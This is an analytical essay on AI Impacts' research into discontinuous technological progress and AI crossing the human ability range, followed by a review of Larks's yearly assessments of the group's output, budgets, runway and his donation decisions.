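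Chess suggests that steady progress could look like a sudden jump. The ratings of the best programs rose so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out, but people noticed when the programs passed the world champion's level. AlexNet is weaker evidence because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with, too few to establish a trend.

Transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can also produce a real jump. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only a few hundred feet. Their speed and range then improved for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, until a plane could fly the whole way at about four times the speed of the best ship. In another 2020 piece that Larks reviewed, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts distinguished how steady past progress was from how predictable it was. Larks thought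 that anyone following aeronautics could presumably have predicted the faster crossing.

AI Impacts' studies of the human range address the same problem by examining how long AI took to get from human beginner to expert level, and then beyond any human, in Go, chess, draughts, StarCraft and ImageNet. Larks described these studies in the 2020 and 2021 reviews. He thought they were relevant because people seem to pay attention to AI in a field only when it starts beating humans. The studies also test one of the eleven arguments, since Grace had said she would take the idea of a human threshold more seriously if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow.

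In board games, the gap between the first programs and those that beat top players was wide enough to give anyone following the games decades of warning. Programs were playing full games of chess by the late 1950s, but Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Draughts took a similar time, from programs of the 1950s to Chinook's man-machine world title in 1994. Go programs date from the late 1960s, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, in 2016.

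AI crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet. The contest began in 2010, and by 2015 the best systems made fewer errors than a trained person had made in a well-known test. The crossing in StarCraft is harder to date. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals in 2019, but Korzekwa argued that it benefited from fast, precise clicking and a wider view of the map. Five cases are too few to show that AI now crosses the human range faster than it used to, but ImageNet shows that a crossing can take only a few years without a measured jump.

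### Can bridges and telegraphs tell us about AGI?

Many people doubt that ships and superconductors can tell us much about AGI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong post, quotes the argument that the arrival of human intelligence was a discontinuity. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, so general intelligence may have a critical threshold, where adding one last component greatly increases capability. Grace's reply about evolution weakens this example but does not refute it. Nobody has a good measure of how intelligence changed over human evolution, so neither side can calculate whether it jumped.

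Another objection is that a technology's early history can be misleading. Cars had crude predecessors for a long time, but these attracted little attention and did not replace horses, so a smooth trend line through them would have been of little use to a carriage maker. On the other side, a commenter in a related discussion argued that sudden growth in the use of a technology is common and matters less than a jump in something people were already working hard to improve, such as the ability to heat a home. Many people competing to improve something have probably found most of the easy gains already.

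Grace's data partly support that reply. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Nuclear weapons were a jump of 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight, but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. By analogy, AI's overall economic value may grow smoothly while particular abilities jump. This is only partly reassuring, because a single ability, such as hacking or designing weapons, could cause a disaster.

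Another commenter pointed out a problem with measuring jumps in years. A technology that is already improving quickly has to improve by an extraordinary amount to get ten years ahead of its trend. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate jump, since its minimum is ten years.

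AI Impacts' thresholds for a sudden jump suit a comparison across centuries of technology, but they are too high to serve as an alarm for AI. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), that length has doubled roughly every seven months. A ten-year jump on this measure would mean about 17 doublings at once, so a system that could do one hour of an expert's work would be followed directly by one that could do about 70 years of it. Far smaller jumps could still catch security teams unprepared.

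The study may be more useful for what it found about changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. This happened with superconductors, where the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. AI may have had a change of pace without a large jump. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, found that two straight lines fit METR's data better than one, but suggested that METR's methods might explain this.

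### How influential was it?

Larks never gave an example of the influence he described, but there is some evidence for it. Grace introduced the eleven arguments on LessWrong in AI Impacts' *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*. A reader who nominated the post in the site's review of 2018 wrote that it "updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", from a position of ignorance. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, linked to the arguments in his advice for people entering the field. Grace said in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that people had told her the list was particularly useful.

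The historical study also led to new research. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere responded to AI Impacts' public request for more cases, and Grace credited him with a detailed independent investigation of ship sizes and voyages around the world. LessWrong's moderators featured Grace's 2020 post. One reader later judged that studying past trends had already yielded most of what it could about AI timelines. Another, who specialised in the subject, replied that hardly anyone had looked at those trends.

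All of this evidence comes from people already interested in AI safety. It supports calling the research "relatively influential" in the debate within that community, where the work gave people a shared set of arguments and cases. None of it shows that an AI company or a government changed its plans because of the research.

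## Verdicts on output, money and whether to donate

Larks liked much of AI Impacts' research, but of his five donation decisions between 2016 and 2020, only the one in 2017 included the group. When he gave reasons for not donating, he usually cited the group's existing funds, its untested plans to grow or the work it had yet to publish.

### How much AI Impacts produced

In 2016 Larks suspected that AI Impacts' weak publishing record limited the attention its work got. He added that this might not matter much, because the intended readers seemed to be people already very interested in AI safety, who might not need help finding the work.

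A year later he wrote that output had risen significantly. Most of the increase came from the survey of AI researchers. Larks also credited the group with data on computing costs and algorithmic progress, and a paper on how a person can supervise a learning system regardless of how it works inside. John Salvatier, then at AI Impacts, was that paper's second author, so by Larks's usual rule most of the credit belonged elsewhere.

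AI Impacts did all this on a budget of about $60,000, roughly half of GCRI's. GCRI produced more work, since Larks discussed six of its pieces from that year, but two were general introductions to catastrophic risk and another was about nuclear war and comets. On AI alone, AI Impacts probably did at least as well per dollar, although co-authors at other institutions did part of the survey work.

AI Impacts's output looked worse relative to its spending in 2019. Spending had more than tripled in a year, from about $90,000 to $316,000, but the number of pieces Larks described rose only from four to five. Grace said that most of the year's work was still unpublished. Larks had faced a harder version of this problem in 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private. He stopped donating to MIRI because outsiders could no longer tell whether its research was any good.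 AI Impacts, by contrast, intended to publish, and its large study of technological jumps came out a few months after the 2019 review.

### A website that keeps changing

Larks judged work by the year it appeared, but by 2020 he had recognized that this was a problem for assessing AI Impacts, which kept much of its research on web pages that it revised continuously. He called the site a private wiki, although anyone could read it. A three-year-old page might contain a month of new work that a list of recent publications would not show. Larks therefore concentrated on the group's dated blog posts, which he admitted was a little unfortunate.

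AI Impacts replied in the comments that it now had a page reviewing its work in 2020, which should be more complete and representative than the posts Larks had listed. It also acknowledged "how annoying the continuously updating wiki model is". Larks added a link to the page on 25 December. In 2016 he had asked every organisation to publish a short yearly account of its goals, results and finances, ideally in early December. The 2020 page could still help donors, but it appeared after he had finished his assessment.

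This probably made AI Impacts look less productive than it was. The effect is hard to estimate, because a revision to an old page can be anything from a corrected figure to a new analysis.

### The posts of 2020 and 2021

The dated posts were more varied than the surveys and historical studies that made the group known. The posts Larks credited in 2020 included two by Daniel Kokotajlo. One distinguished AI systems that outperform their rivals from those that are cheaper and those that arrive sooner, a simple division that Larks found useful. The other was a simulator that generates random futures based on the probabilities a reader enters for various developments before AGI. Running it repeatedly gives readers a sense of what their beliefs imply.

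Rick Korzekwa looked for cases in which people had acted in advance to solve an unprecedented problem. He found no better example than the well-known one of Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret before anyone had built a bomb. Larks thought this could mean either that people nearly always get some feedback before a disaster, which would be encouraging, or that AI requires a kind of foresight that people have hardly ever managed. He added that the search was preliminary, so the result might not mean much. The last of the shorter posts, by Grace, reported that AI had mastered Atari video games significantly earlier than experts expected.

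Grace's main post of 2021 answered an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argued that no event would act as a fire alarm for AGI. He said a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Grace argued that alarms also do more ordinary things, such as providing evidence of a fire and making it unpleasant to stay. Larks found her persuasive about fire alarms but still agreed with Yudkowsky's main conclusion that AGI has no such alarm and people should know that.

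He gave no opinion on the other work he listed for 2021:

- In the AI Vignettes Project, people wrote short stories about how AI might develop, and others criticised them to make them more plausible.
- A study of flight found that animals use energy much more efficiently than aircraft do.
- Grace set out an argument that AI could be an existential risk because its effects will be so large, together with some replies.
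- She also argued that an AI with weak goals will tend to develop stronger ones, because inconsistent preferences are costly to the system that has them.

### The same pages in two reviews

In 2021, Larks began his account of AI Impacts' research with five pages studying how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. He had described the same pages in nearly the same words in his 2020 review. All five were already online when that review appeared in December 2020, so they were not new work in 2021.

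This seems inconsistent with a rule Larks had applied to MIRI. In 2017 he refused to give MIRI further credit for a paper on logical uncertainty that had helped to win his endorsement the year before, writing that organisations "don't get credit for the same work two years running". Larks may have carried the paragraph over with the rest of his description, and AI Impacts may have revised the pages in the meantime. He had no scoring formula, so the repetition did not add points to a total. But it could mislead a donor who read only the 2021 review, because it made AI Impacts look more productive than it was in a year when it had one or two staff.

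### Budgets and reserves

In 2016 AI Impacts apparently needed no more money. It had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. In 2017 the only financial figure Larks reported was the budget, about $60,000, though Larks also said that extra donations would pay for more part-time researchers. The later reviews contain enough figures to calculate how long AI Impacts's money would last at its planned and current rates of spending.

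| Review | Spent that year | Planned for next year | Cash and pledges | Runway at planned spending | Runway at current spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $90,000 | About $360,000 | Just over $400,000 | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 2019 | $316,398 | $325,000 | $269,590 | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 2020 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 | 0.95 years | 0.6 years |
| 2021 | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |

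Larks later lowered the spending figure for 2020 to $280,000. The original was presumably an estimate, since the year had not quite ended. The 2019 figure changed only through rounding.

In both 2019 and 2020, AI Impacts spent 12% to 14% less than planned, based on the corrected figure. In 2021 it spent 20% more than planned, despite having fewer people. Larks gave no breakdown of the costs.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the group raised each year, which is its spending plus the change in its reserves. That comes to a little over $180,000 for 2019, about $200,000 for 2020 and about $390,000 for 2021. These figures are approximate because the reserves include pledges, which donors may pay in a later year. They suggest that AI Impacts grew in 2019 by using up its savings, and that the $200,000 it planned to spend in 2021 was about what it had been raising.

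The runway for 2021 depends heavily on the spending rate assumed. The group's $340,000 would have lasted about six months at the planned $650,000 a year, or about seventeen months at the $240,000 a year it had just spent. The true figure would probably have been somewhere between, because a group of one or two people can't hire enough staff to spend at the higher rate from January. If spending had risen steadily through 2022 and totalled $650,000 by the end of December, the money would have lasted about eight months.

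AI Impacts needed to raise only another $310,000 to pay for the whole plan, and it had apparently raised more than that in 2021. This comparison was more useful to someone deciding whether to donate than the six-month runway. The group could survive for over a year without new money if it stayed small, so a donation would mainly have helped it grow.

### Could the group grow?

Adam Gleave was sceptical as early as 2018 that AI Impacts could scale. He had won the 2017 donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who chooses where all the money goes. He still gave some of the money to AI Impacts because its work impressed him. Larks also worried about whether small groups in general could scale.

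GCRI was trying to grow at the same time as AI Impacts, and Gleave had given money to both. GCRI planned to make its part-time researchers full-time, while AI Impacts planned to hire new people. Larks considered GCRI's approach much less risky because GCRI already knew how good its researchers were.

The first year's results did not support this. GCRI took on a second full-time employee in 2019, but Larks described three of its pieces that year, down from nine in 2018. GCRI attributed the drop partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality over quantity, which Gleave had recommended. AI Impacts produced five small public pieces and most of its study of 38 technological trends. Counting pieces is a crude measure, and AI Impacts had increased its spending by far more than GCRI, but hiring did not obviously go worse at AI Impacts.

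AI Impacts had trouble keeping its staff. Kokotajlo left during 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, though Larks thought the move might be temporary. Asya Bergal, who had co-written one of the 2019 pieces, was also considering a move to FHI. In 2021 Larks credited Kokotajlo's work on what brains and aeroplanes suggest about AI timelines to the Center on Long-Term Risk, although the subject would have suited AI Impacts well. AI Impacts had only one or two people for most of that year. Larks had described a different problem, that a larger group gets less done per dollar, but the loss of staff meant AI Impacts was planning to expand for a second time.

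### Larks's own donations

Larks wrote his donation decisions in cipher and did not state the amounts. In 2016 he chose to donate to MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more going to MIRI, and planned a smaller gift to GCRI. He left out AI Impacts, which made sense because it was not short of money.

In 2017 Larks promised significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and "a much smaller one" to AI Impacts. He did not explain the difference. It may partly reflect the groups' sizes, since a gift that would hardly affect MIRI's $1.9 million budget could have covered much of AI Impacts' spending for the year.

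Larks gave his fullest explanation in 2018. He thought AI Impacts and GCRI were in similar positions, but he preferred GCRI's way of growing and believed AI Impacts already had enough money to try its own. The figures support his view of AI Impacts's funding. It could pay for just over a year at its planned size, while GCRI's roughly $280,000 would last less than seven months at the $500,000 or so a year it wanted to spend. Larks donated to GCRI and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, and said he might well give to AI Impacts in 2019 if it grew effectively.

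In 2019, Larks said AI Impacts had done "some nice small projects" on a modest budget, but he wanted to see the results of its large ones first, in keeping with his preference for finished work. He was more lenient with GCRI, donating again despite its lower output in case the drop was only a matter of timing. AI Impacts needed money more urgently, with 0.8 years of runway against GCRI's 1.2, but GCRI had a record of producing a lot on very little money.

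Larks praised the large project when it appeared in 2020, but his donation decision that year did not mention AI Impacts. He chose CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund, and said he would probably also give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides practical support to university research groups. None of the three specialised in strategy research, which fits the lower value he had placed on it since 2018. AI Impacts also planned to spend less the following year, so it was no longer asking donors to pay for an expansion.

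Some of Larks's money went to people who knew AI Impacts well. Bergal and Gleave became managers of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020, and Bergal was leading it by the end of 2021.

### Since 2022

AI Impacts entered 2022 planning to hire again, with enough money for about half of its planned budget. It stayed open after that money was due to run out, and ran further surveys of AI researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 survey were still not on the group's blog in May 2026. Larks gave credit for finished work, so that survey would not yet have counted under his rules.
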